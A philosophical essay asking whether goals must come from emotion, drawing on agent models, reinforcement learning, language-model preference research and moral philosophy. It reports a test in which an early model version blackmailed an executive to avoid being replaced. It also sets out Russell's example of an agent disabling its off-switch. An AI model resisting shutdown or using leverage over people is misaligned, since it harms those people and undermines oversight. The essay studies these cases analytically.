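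Some designers used another name, "motivations", for the source of an agent's goals. *Goal Generation and Adoption in Hierarchical Agent Models* (Luck and d'Inverno, 1995) distinguishes agents that serve goals given to them by others from autonomous agents, which generate their own goals from motivations. Motivations are desires or preferences that lead to goals without being goals themselves. Greed, for example, doesn't specify an outcome, but it can lead to the goal of robbing a bank.

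Their example is a robot on a car production line that has three motivations. Achievement means fixing tyres to cars, hunger means keeping up its power, and self-preservation means avoiding breakdowns. The robot has a store of possible goals and a function that scores how much each set of goals would serve its motivations in the present circumstances. It adopts the set with the highest score. Suppose that with a full battery the function gives 5 to fitting the next tyre, 1 to recharging and 0 to pausing, so the robot fits the tyre. When its battery is low, recharging might score 8, so it would go to the charger instead. If it had worked so long that it was about to overheat, pausing would score highest.

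Galef complained that nothing led into the box marked "Goal" in the Spock model. Here something does, and the calculation includes no term for feeling. The robot's "hunger" is a need for power, and Scheutz warns against treating such labels as evidence that a machine has the human state. He points out that having an emotion, having a feeling and being aware of either would each require different things of a machine, and a low battery reading isn't enough for any of them.

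But Luck and d'Inverno use "goal" very loosely. They say that a cup holding someone's coffee is her agent and satisfies her goal, though they don't think the cup has a goal. The robot would have a goal in the stricter sense only if it represented having a full battery and chose its route to the charger because it had information that the route led there. An engineer could build that in. The more serious limitation is that somebody had to choose the three motivations, and the model doesn't specify how motivations change. So the robot generates instrumental goals, and perhaps some final ones, from tendencies it didn't generate.

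A defender of Galef may say that these tendencies belong to the engineers, who have feelings. That would explain how the robot got its goals, but the robot still has them. Natural selection produced human tendencies too, and nobody concludes that a hungry woman's goal of eating lunch belongs to natural selection.

### Is a reward signal a feeling?

Many artificial agents learn by reinforcement, as the habit in the lever-pressing model did. After each action they receive a number, called the reward, and learn from it. If the reward is a kind of pleasure, these agents aren't examples of goals without affect. Chalmers mentions the proposal that affect in such a system is reward or expected reward, but calls it speculative and says there is little consensus.

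The proposal is somewhat plausible, because reward plays a role in learning much like the one Carruthers gives to valence, which he thinks can be unconscious.

But the number by itself can't be a measure of pleasure or pain. Suppose a robot runs for ten minutes each morning, whatever it does. In one version, it receives 1 for every minute in which its owner has coffee and 0 for every other minute. In another version, it receives 0 for every minute with coffee and −1 for every minute without. Whatever the robot does, its total in the second version is exactly 10 lower:

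| Minutes with coffee | Total, first version | Total, second version |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | −2 |
| 5 | 5 | −5 |
| 0 | 0 | −10 |

The best behaviour is therefore the same in both. If positive rewards were pleasant and negative ones unpleasant, one robot's life would be mildly pleasant and the other's mildly miserable, even though they would have reason to do the same things.

A better candidate for the robot's affect is the difference between the reward it receives and the reward it expected. Subtracting 1 from every reward doesn't change this difference once the robot has learned to expect 1 less. The proposal also fits the idea that people are pleased by good news and not by what they already knew. But if coffee always arrives when the robot presses a certain switch, its predictions will eventually be perfect and the difference will be zero, yet it will go on pressing the switch. So on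 this proposal, affect might explain how the robot learned to value the switch, but the robot wouldn't need affect to keep pressing it. As with Balleine's rats, a value set by affect may outlast the affect.

Other artificial agents don't learn from reward. An engineer could give a delivery robot a map and an address and program it to find and follow the shortest route. If a road is closed, it looks for another route, and if the customer cancels, it turns back. It represents an outcome and selects its movements because it has information that they will bring that outcome about. It ranks routes, but it has no reward signal and never learns that a result was better than expected. It seems to have a very simple goal, yet nothing in it plays the role Carruthers gives to valence in learning. Someone could call its ranking of routes a form of valence, but then anything that settles a choice would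 count as valence.

### Self-preservation without a survival instinct

People who doubt that an unemotional machine could have goals of its own often use survival as their example, because humans fear death and machines presumably don't. In the 2019 Scientific American essay *Don’t Fear the Terminator*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argue that this difference should reassure us. They attribute the fear of an AI takeover to confusing intelligence with the drive to dominate. They say intelligence is the ability to pursue goals and doesn't supply them. Animals got their survival instinct from natural selection, they argue, but AI systems didn't evolve and don't need one, so their intelligence "can serve whatever goals we set for it".

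The computer scientist Stuart Russell disagreed in a public exchange that LessWrong later reproduced as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. *Fetch The Coffee!*, a response to the debate, quotes his main argument. Russell describes a toy Markov decision process, a mathematical model of an agent whose actions have uncertain results. The agent is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human might switch it off, but it can press a button to switch off the human first. Russell says the agent will necessarily press the button, and that this takes "no built-in emotions, no built-in survival instinct", only the desire to fetch the coffee.

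Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and the agent is certain to fetch it unless the human switches it off first, which happens with probability 0.01.

Leave the human alone: 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99

Press the button: 1 × 1 = 1

Pressing is better at any probability above zero, because only the coffee counts. Like the courier on the icy bridge, the agent doesn't value its own survival.

LeCun replied that the robot would no longer have a reason to stay on once it had delivered the coffee, and that only an incompetent designer would leave safeguards out of its objective. Both points are fair, but neither contradicts Russell's. Suppose the designer subtracts 0.02 for pressing the button. Pressing is now worth 0.98, so the agent leaves the human alone. If the probability of being switched off rises to 0.05, leaving the human alone is worth only 0.95, and the agent presses the button again. The safeguard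 works only if the penalty is large enough for the circumstances, which the designer may not be able to foresee.

Zador and LeCun are right that intelligence doesn't by itself give an agent the final goal of surviving, and Russell is right that survival can become an instrumental goal for an agent with almost any other goal. Neither side thinks a machine needs emotion to have goals. Zador and LeCun assume that an AI without instincts will still pursue the goals we set, and Russell assumes that an agent can want to fetch coffee and nothing else. Russell's mathematics shows which behaviour is best for a given reward, but it doesn't show that the agent has a goal, because a machine that followed a stored table of moves could behave the same way without representing coffee at all.

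*The Selfish Machine* also questions the premise that selection plays no part in how AI develops. If companies copied the systems that were hardest to switch off and discarded the rest, selection could favour a tendency to survive for its own sake. Even then, the systems wouldn't necessarily be afraid, since selection also favours plants that survive.

### The preferences of language models

A language model is a program trained to predict text, and companies train some of these models further to answer questions and carry out tasks. In early 2025, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues tested whether such models have preferences by having them choose between many pairs of outcomes. They reported in *Utility Engineering* that larger models' choices were more consistent and fitted a single set of utilities better.

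Critics doubt that such choices reveal anything stable. Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, also in 2025, found that models' answers to questions about values varied greatly with the question's format. If a model's ranking changes when someone rewords the options, that ranking may be a product of the test. Someone who reliably orders whichever drink the waiter mentions first has a consistent habit but no preference for tea.

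In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry argues that the apparent deceptions of some language models are like a chatbot's declarations of love, an appearance copied from human text. He thinks they involve neither a conscious intention nor a "locus of interest", by which he means an agent whose future survival is at stake in a process of replication and selection. The caution about copied appearances is reasonable, but requiring a locus of interest is too strict. Chalmers's Vulcans could want to advance science even if no process of selection had produced them. It would be more informative to check whether a model changes its plan when the outcome it seems to be pursuing is no longer available.

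If a model does have stable preferences, emotion might be involved in them. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) investigated this in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model made by their employer, Anthropic. For each of 171 emotion words, they had the model write stories about characters who felt that emotion, then recorded its internal activity as it processed the stories. They averaged the activity for each emotion and subtracted the average across all of them to get a pattern, or "vector", for that emotion. These patterns also appeared where expected in other texts. For example, the "afraid" pattern was stronger when a user reported taking a larger, more dangerous dose of a painkiller.

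They then gave the model a choice between two activities at a time, from a list of 64. The 4,032 questions covered every pair in both orders, which helps with the problem of the waiter's customer. From the answers they calculated a score for each activity, using the Elo system that ranks chess players:

| Activity | Score |
|---|---|
| Being trusted with something important to someone | 2465 |
| Formatting data into tables and spreadsheets | 1374 |
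| Helping someone defraud elderly people of their savings | 583 |

Activities whose descriptions more strongly activated the pattern for "blissful" tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.71), while those that more strongly activated the pattern for "hostile" tended to score lower (−0.74).

To test whether the patterns affect the model's choices or only correlate with them, the researchers also added the patterns artificially while the model was processing the descriptions of half the activities. Adding "blissful" raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, a rise of 212 would take an option from an even chance of being chosen to about 77 per cent, and a fall of 303 would take it to about 15 per cent. Across the 35 emotions tested, those that had correlated most strongly with preference also tended to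 shift it most when added, with a correlation of 0.85.

This is good evidence that the patterns can change the model's stated preferences, but not that the model needs them to have preferences. Adding the patterns could change which option the model names even if it would have had a preference without them. The added pattern may also have changed how the model interpreted the option, just as a traveller who is told that Leeds is blissful in June may choose it because her beliefs about it have changed. The model also named its preferred activity without having to pursue any of them.

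Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the same research, also describes a test of the model's actions. An early version of the model acts as an email assistant at a fictional company and learns that the company is about to replace it, and that the executive in charge is having an affair. In a set of tests like this one, it resorted to blackmail 22 per cent of the time. Strengthening the pattern for "desperate" made blackmail more common, while strengthening "calm" made it less common. The version that Anthropic released rarely resorts to blackmail.

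The results for anger are the most interesting for a theory of goals. A moderate amount of the "anger" pattern increased blackmail, but a large amount led the model to expose the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage. If the model's goal was to avoid being replaced, blackmail served that goal and exposing the affair defeated it. So the pattern didn't simply make the model pursue the same goal harder. It may have introduced another goal, such as harming the executive, or just made an angry-sounding response more likely, much as Wiegman thinks anger can move a person without giving him a goal.

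The blackmail also suggests a source of self-preserving behaviour that Zador and LeCun don't consider. Although the model didn't evolve, it learned from text written by people who did. It could have picked up the behaviour from stories in which characters fight to stay alive, or worked out that it couldn't do its job if the company replaced it. The test doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

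### Emotion concepts and feelings

Anthropic calls the states it found "functional emotions", and says that none of this shows whether language models feel anything. The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about emotions* compares this use of "emotion" to the way we use "memory". Remembering is an experience for a person, but a laptop has memory simply because it can store and retrieve information. In the same way, something could have fear in a functional sense if danger caused a state in it that led to caution, whether or not it felt afraid.

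*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) argues that even this may be too generous. A model trained on human text will represent how fear, anger and shame are related, because people write about them. Those representations can influence what the model writes next simply because it uses them to predict text. To show that the emotions belong to the model, researchers would need to find states that track what has happened to the model itself and can't be fully explained by the human concepts in its training data.

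The evidence on this is mixed so far. The pattern for "afraid" rose with the user's dose of painkiller, which endangered the user, not the model. The pattern for "desperate" rose when the model was nearing the limit on how much text it could produce in a long coding session, which is closer to a problem of its own. But a writer describing a character who is running out of time would also use the concept of desperation. Anthropic reports that the patterns mostly reflect whatever emotion is relevant to the current text, such as the characters' emotions when the model writes a story. Sofroniew and colleagues didn't find a lasting emotional state in the model's activity, though they say the model could keep track of one by looking back over the conversation.

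This makes the patterns unlike a father's lasting concern for his daughter, and it is hard to see how a passing pattern could sustain a goal through a long task. But they have one advantage over human emotions as evidence, which is that researchers could in principle remove every emotion pattern they had found and ask the model to choose between the 64 activities again. If the scores stayed in much the same order, the model's preferences wouldn't depend on those patterns. If the order disappeared while the model could still describe the activities and answer factual questions about them, that would support Galef, at least for a functional sense of emotion, though it wouldn't show that the model had ever felt anything.

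## Whether emotions justify the goals they prompt

Jealousy may fully explain why a man wants to read his wife's messages, but he may still have no good reason to read them. Similarly, even if Galef is right that human goals come from emotion, an emotion might cause a goal without giving anyone a normative reason to pursue it.

### Can you be wrong about what you want?

Galef holds that you can't be wrong about what you want, but she criticises emotions that rest on a false belief, such as the wife's anger about her presentation. Her other examples in *Communicating rationality to the public* include guilt about something you didn't cause and couldn't have prevented, and depression based on the false belief that you can do nothing to improve your life. She also calls an emotion instrumentally irrational if it works against your aims. Envy, for instance, may be unpleasant, damage your friendships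 and never prompt you to change anything.

She adds that people can change their feelings, and through them their goals. Cognitive therapists ask patients to write down the thought behind a feeling and then look for evidence that the thought is true. Someone who spends every evening on the couch but would like to be more compassionate could look at pictures of suffering refugees and imagine her own family in their place.

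Nesov complained that this leaves a "status quo justification" for whatever people already feel. A man might enjoy humiliating waiters, know that it hurts them, lose nothing by it, and have no wish to be kinder. His pleasure would pass both of Galef's tests, so anyone who thinks he should stop would have to criticize it on other grounds.

Hume had proposed nearly the same two tests. He thought we could call a passion unreasonable only if it rested on a belief in something that doesn't exist, or if it led us to choose means that wouldn't achieve our end. Even then, he said, the mistake is in the judgement and not in the passion. If he longs for a fruit and you convince him that it tastes bad, his longing stops. If he made neither mistake, it would not be contrary to reason for him to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on his finger.

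Hume also wrote that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions", but this doesn't justify following one's feelings. He says that when a passion involves neither mistake, the understanding "can neither justify nor condemn it". If he is right, reason gives no grounds for criticising or supporting the man who humiliates waiters, so a goal can be immune to rational criticism without being justified. Hume could still condemn the man, because he thought moral disapproval was itself a sentiment.

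### Williams on internal reasons

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Max and Caroline, who are deciding whether to eat at a restaurant called the Alcove. Caroline mentions its doughnut-sized onion rings, and Max mentions the difficulty of parking. Each feels some motivation both to go and not to go. Internalists about reasons think every reason for action has some connection of this kind with the agent's motivation, and externalists deny this.

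In *Internal and external reasons*, the British philosopher Bernard Williams defended internalism, the view that a person has a reason to do something only if she could come to be motivated to do it by deliberating soundly from her "subjective motivational set", or S. S contains everything that can motivate her, including her desires, loyalties, projects and patterns of emotional reaction.

Williams didn't think that every desire provides a reason. Suppose a man wants a gin and tonic, but the bottle he believes contains gin contains petrol. Williams says the man wrongly thinks he has a reason to mix the contents with tonic and drink them. A jealous husband whose wife is faithful is in a similar position.

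Deliberation can do more than find means to ends. It can show someone how to fit two aims into one week or what would make an evening entertaining, and it can remove a desire. A man who wants revenge on his brother may stop wanting it once he vividly imagines his nieces' faces. So Williams allows more criticism of feelings than Nesov feared, but the criticism has to start from something the person already cares about.

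His argument against external reasons uses a story by Henry James. Owen Wingrave's family insist that he must join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life, and nothing in his S would lead him to enlist. His family think he has a reason to do so anyway. Williams argues roughly as follows:

1. If something is a reason for a person to act, she must be able to act for that reason, and it would then help to explain her action.
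2. Only something that motivates a person can explain what she does intentionally.
3. An external reason holds whatever her motives are, so it could explain her action only if she came to believe in it and so acquired a new motive.
4. She must come to believe in it by deliberating correctly, and not because a moving speech swept her along.
5. But she can deliberate only from motives she already has, and if those lead her to the new motive, the reason was internal all along.
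6. So there are no external reasons.

Externalists reject step 5. Korsgaard's reply to Hume applies here too, because Williams assumes that correct reasoning can lead someone to a new end only from an old one. Owen is also a poor test case. Most of us doubt that he ought to enlist, but that may be because family pride is a bad reason for becoming a soldier, not because it is an external one.

Williams considers a harder case, a man who refuses the medicine he needs. We usually say he has a reason to take it, because we suspect that at some level he wants to be well. But if he really doesn't want this, has no false beliefs and couldn't come to want it by deliberating, Williams accepts that he has no reason to take the medicine. We can still call him imprudent, or say that things would be better if he took it, but Williams thinks calling him irrational would be "bluff".

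Even if Williams is right, emotions aren't the only possible source of reasons. He uses "desire" as a formal term for anything in S, so the courier who values only delivered letters has an internal reason to check the ice even if he has never felt anything. Galef would still need to show that everything in a person's S depends on emotion.

### The man who doesn't care about Tuesdays

The British philosopher Derek Parfit thought that some desires are irrational even when they rest on no mistake. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagined a man who cares in the usual way about all his future pains and pleasures except those that will fall on a Tuesday. The man chooses an agonising operation on Tuesday over a mildly painful one on Wednesday. He knows that it will hurt far more, that he will be the one suffering, and that "Tuesday" is only a name in a calendar. When Tuesday comes, he minds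 the pain as much as anyone would. Parfit says the man is irrational because the day of the week is no reason to prefer the worse of two pains.

On Monday, the man's preferences can have this fault and still meet all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions for expected utility theory. If Parfit is right, being rational takes more than having consistent preferences.

A defender of Williams might look for the fault in how the man's preferences change. On Monday, he would pay £10 to move his operation from Wednesday to Tuesday. Just after midnight, he would be terrified and would pay at least £10 to move it back, leaving him with his original appointment and at least £20 poorer. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) reports a related point by the American philosopher Sharon Street, that the man would be at war with himself over time, as his earlier selves plotted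 to make his Tuesday self suffer. Perhaps we call him irrational because of this conflict, and not because his preference on Monday is irrational in itself. If we remove the conflict by supposing that he doesn't mind the pain on Tuesday either, it becomes doubtful that he is in agony.

Parfit later used a simpler case against the view that a person has reason only to satisfy her present desires, which he called subjectivism. The philosopher T. R. Edward sets out the argument. Imagine someone who doesn't care about future agony:

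1. This person has a reason to avoid future agony.
2. Subjectivism implies that he has no such reason.
3. So subjectivism is false.

The argument requires only that someone could lack the desire to avoid future agony, and Parfit's description of such a person seems coherent. Parfit answered the objection that everybody has this desire by saying that many people who believed in Hell tried to stop sinning only when they fell ill and Hell seemed near. These sinners are weak evidence, because they may have feared Hell all along but wanted to sin more.

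Subjectivists can reject premise 1, as Williams would have to if no sound deliberation could make the man care, or they can revise their theory to count future desires too. On Tuesday the man will desperately want the pain to stop, and that could give him a reason on Monday to prevent it. This revision gives a more believable answer, but it abandons Williams's idea that the man must be able to reach his reasons from the motives he has now.

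Parfit concluded that all reasons are external. Feelings are still important in his view, since agony is bad largely because of how it feels. But he holds that a man who feels no dread on Monday about a painful operation on Tuesday still has a reason to avoid it, because the reason comes from the pain rather than the dread.

### Emotions as perceptions of value

If reasons exist whether or not we care about them, emotions might help us notice them. The philosophers Sabine Döring and Christine Tappolet think that emotions resemble perceptions. On this view, the hiker's fear presents the bear as dangerous, much as her eyesight presents it as brown. We normally trust our eyes unless we have grounds for doubt, and Döring and Tappolet think emotions deserve some of the same trust, although emotions can mislead us.

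On this account, emotions have authority because they make people aware of reasons, not because they create them. A driver should stop because the light is red, and seeing it only makes her aware of this. In the same way, the danger gives the hiker a reason to back away, and her fear makes her aware of it. A hiker who felt no fear would have the same reason but might not notice it.

Helm and others have objected that we criticise emotions in a way that we don't criticise perceptions. When arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal, one still looks longer even after you have measured both, and nobody would call you irrational for seeing it that way. But we do think there is something irrational about a visitor to the Grand Canyon who stays afraid on a platform she judges to be safe. Tappolet replies that people can train their emotions far more than their eyesight. Calling the visitor's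 fear irrational may then be a way of saying that she should work on it. This seems a reasonable account of the criticism, at least for fears that respond to practice.

Another objection is that people have reasons for their emotions. If you ask the hiker why she is afraid, she can say that the bear is large and coming towards her, but she has no similar answer if you ask why the bear looks brown. However, the bear's size and movement already justify her belief that it is dangerous, so her fear adds no evidence. Defenders have a stronger case when people can't say what they are responding to. A nurse may feel uneasy about a patient before she can name a symptom. If such feelings have often proved right, her unease is evidence that something is wrong, but her record is what makes it evidence, as it was for the magistrate who trusted her gut about witnesses.

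We can check the nurse's record by seeing which patients became ill. It is harder to check whether the people we admire are usually admirable, or whether disgust at a neighbour's marriage is evidence of anything bad about it. Other people's feelings aren't an independent check if they could be misleading in the same way.

The priority argument also limits what some emotions could reveal. A father's fear of a fire can justify the instrumental goal of putting it out, but not the final goal of keeping his daughter safe, which he must already have to be afraid for her. Love and delight are more likely to reveal final goals. The man who fell in love with a seaside town may have noticed something about it that was worth having for its own sake.

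### Greenspan on comfort and discomfort

Patricia Greenspan, an American philosopher, gives feeling a larger role in justification. She agrees that emotions involve evaluations, so that fear presents something as a threat and anger presents it as an offence. But she adds that the discomfort of fear or anger is itself bad, which gives the person a further reason to change the situation. Pleasant emotions such as joy give the person a further reason to keep things as they are.

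According to Greenspan, an emotion can be reasonable when it fits only part of the evidence, whereas a belief should reflect all of it. Someone waiting for the results of a medical test might reasonably feel somewhat worried or fairly hopeful, because each response fits part of what she knows. Panic would be unreasonable if nothing in the evidence supported it. Greenspan also discusses a husband who feels jealous when his wife exchanges a glance with another man at a party. If he knows that they are colleagues reacting to someone else's professional blunder, his jealousy is inappropriate, even if it is natural.

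Greenspan raises a dilemma for her own account. If an emotion justifies action because of its evaluation, it does so only if the evaluation is correct, and the feeling seems to add nothing. If it justifies action because it is unpleasant, it is no different from a headache, which can be a reason to stay at home but isn't a judgement about anything. She answers with the example of someone who hates discos. An evening at one would be so awful that this person couldn't stand it, and that would make it more awful. The evaluation and the feeling support each other and together make a single, stronger reason to decline an invitation.

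This works for the disco, where the evening would be bad mostly because she would hate it. It also works for much of food, music and holidays, where a person's feelings do a lot to determine which option is better for her. It works less well for the woman on the quay, because the boat would be just as likely to sink if she felt calm. A man terrified of a harmless dog has a reason to cross the road, but he would gain only relief, which a calming pill would give him just as well. So his discomfort justifies the goal of ending his fear but doesn't justify the goal of escaping from the dog.

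Greenspan considers the related worry that someone who helps others to relieve her own distress seems to be acting for her own sake. Greenspan replies that the evaluation within an emotion can be about someone else, as when compassion involves seeing a stranger's suffering as bad. But then the stranger's suffering seems to be the main reason to help. The helper's distress may give her another reason, but the stranger would still need help even if the helper felt nothing.

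### When it pays to be angry

A person can have a reason to feel an emotion even if it is a poor guide to what is valuable. Greenspan describes letting oneself get angry before confronting someone at a shop about a complaint. The economists Robert Frank and Jack Hirshleifer argued in the 1980s that emotions can also help a person by making their threats and promises believable.

Suppose a customer pays a furniture maker in advance. If the maker delivers what he promised, each gains £50. If he delivers rubbish, he gains £100 and the customer loses £40. She could then take him to court, which would cost her another £30 and him £120, but she would recover nothing.

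A calm customer who cares only about money wouldn't sue, because she would rather lose £40 than £70. If the maker knows this, he will cheat her. But suppose he knows that she would be furious and sue whatever it cost. Cheating would then leave him with £100 − £120 = −£20, so he does better by being honest.

| | Calm customer | Customer known to be vengeful |
|---|---|---|
| Maker's result if he cheats | £100 | −£20 |
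| Maker's result if he is honest | £50 | £50 |
| What he does | Cheats | Delivers the furniture |
| Customer's result | −£40 | £50 |

Her temper is worth £90 to her, although she never has to lose it. It works only if the maker can recognise it. If he thinks there is a probability p that she is vengeful, cheating is worth

100 × (1 − p) − 20 × p = 100 − 120p

This is less than the £50 he gets for honesty if p is above 5/12, or about 42 per cent. If anyone could easily fake a temper, makers would learn to ignore it, so it matters that people find real anger hard to produce or suppress at will.

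A temper also has costs. Suppose some makers don't notice that she is vengeful and cheat her anyway. If q is their share of the trade, her average result is

50 × (1 − q) − 70 × q = 50 − 120q

A calm customer loses £40 every time, so the vengeful one does better on average as long as more than one in four makers notice.

So the customer can have a decision-theoretic reason to become someone who gets angry, but it doesn't follow that she has a good reason to sue once a maker has cheated her. By her earlier, calm preferences, suing turns a loss of £40 into a loss of £70. Her anger may change those preferences. If revenge is now worth £45 to her, suing is rational by her new preferences, because it leaves her at −£70 + £45 = −£25 rather than −£40. But wanting revenge enough to pay for it doesn't show that revenge is worth having.

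The example gives little support to the claim that goals come from emotion, because the customer wanted good furniture before anger played any part. Her anger is a means of making sure she carries out her threat, but a contract could do the same. If she could sign one that obliged a lawyer to sue anyone who cheated her, at her expense, and show it to the maker, she could deter him without feeling anything.

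### Pearce and Yudkowsky on agony

The British philosopher David Pearce, who wants to abolish suffering, holds that some feelings give a reason to anyone who understands them. He defended this view in 2013 in a long exchange with Yudkowsky on LessWrong, under an introduction to decision theory that used a woman choosing a hamburger as an example of rational choice. Pearce called her irrational because she ignored the cow's much stronger preference not to be harmed. He thought that rationality requires us to weigh everyone's experiences impartially. His argument can be put like this:

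1. Agony is compelling to whoever feels it, because it demands that it should stop.
2. A mind that doesn't grasp this doesn't fully understand agony.
3. A mind that does grasp it will care about preventing agony, whoever's it is.
4. So no mind with a full understanding of the world would be indifferent to agony.

Yudkowsky answered by imagining an AI that always chooses the action it expects to produce the most paperclips. It neither suffers nor enjoys anything, but it could model human brains completely and predict exactly what people in agony would do and say. Their agony would influence its choices only if it affected the number of paperclips. He argued that anyone who can calculate which actions lead to the most paperclips can connect that calculation to a machine that carries them out, and nothing about agony would interrupt the process.

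Pearce thought such a machine would lack a kind of knowledge, because predicting a scream isn't the same as knowing how pain feels. Yudkowsky replied that if understanding a state means being moved by it, then nobody could claim to understand a conscious mind that found paperclips irresistible unless he too began to make them.

Pearce may be right that a being who had never felt pain would be missing some knowledge. But step 3 is doubtful even for people, since a torturer may have suffered agony himself and know well what he is inflicting. Pearce answers that people who disregard others are under the illusion that they are the centre of the universe, and so fail to grasp that other people's pain is as real as their own. But if he counts indifference as proof of this failure, step 3 becomes true by definition. Another commenter pointed out that even if the AI's model of a suffering person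 really suffered, the AI would carry on as before unless that suffering influenced its decisions.

Pearce's own remark that drugs can produce bliss without desire also counts against him. If that is true, a feeling can be intensely good without motivating even the person who has it. Agony might be different, but Lewis's example of a man whose pain doesn't play its usual role is a reason to doubt that.

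These objections concern whether agony must *move* every mind, but Pearce also thought that agony gives every mind a reason to prevent it. Yudkowsky agreed that happiness really is better than paperclips, but thought that the AI could know this is true in the human sense of "better" and still not care. On Parfit's view, the AI could have a reason to prevent agony even if it couldn't respond to that reason. On Williams's view, it has no such reason, although preventing agony would make the world better.

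### Does evolution discredit our values?

When her friend put her wish to live down to natural selection, the woman on the quay could agree without giving up the wish. In 2006, however, Street argued that evolution causes serious trouble for realism about value, the view that some things are good or bad independently of anyone's attitudes. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Natural selection has strongly influenced what people value.
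2. Either it tended to lead us towards independent truths about value, or it didn't.
3. If it didn't, it would be an extraordinary coincidence if our values were mostly correct.
4. If it did, there should be some advantage in recognising these truths. But biologists have a simpler explanation, that people who valued their children, for instance, looked after them and so left more descendants, whether or not children have independent value.
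5. So realists can't explain why we should trust our values.

Charles Darwin observed that if people had evolved under the same conditions as hive bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. Those women would be as confident in their attitudes as we are in ours. If value is independent of attitudes, we would need some reason to think that we, rather than they, had happened to evolve the correct ones.

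The argument applies to careful reflection as well as to emotions, because when we use one value to correct another, evolution may have influenced both. Street concludes that we should give up realism, not our values, so the argument doesn't imply that the woman should stop caring about her life. If value depends on our attitudes, her wish to live can give her a reason to stay ashore, much as Williams thought, and it doesn't matter that the wish evolved. Her friend's remark would be a problem only if she believed that her life had a value independent of what anyone cared about.

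The philosopher David Enoch defends realism by arguing that the match between values and truths needn't be a coincidence. Selection favours creatures that value whatever helps them survive. If survival is usually good, their values will tend to be roughly right, even though selection never responded to truths about value. Street objects that Enoch assumes survival is good, which is the kind of belief her argument puts in doubt. Realists can answer that we also have to rely on our senses to test whether they are reliable. That is true, but Darwin's bees could defend their values in the same way, by assuming that the good of the hive matters most and then finding that evolution had luckily led them to value it.

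Pain is a better case for the realist, because someone in agony seems to know directly that it is bad, without trusting an evolved instinct. Street replies that an experience counts as pain partly because the person having it is disposed to want it to stop, so its badness depends on an attitude. A realist like Parfit can grant that agony is bad only for those who mind it. But he would still say that the man who doesn't care about future Tuesdays has a reason on Monday to avoid agony on Tuesday, since he will mind it very much then.
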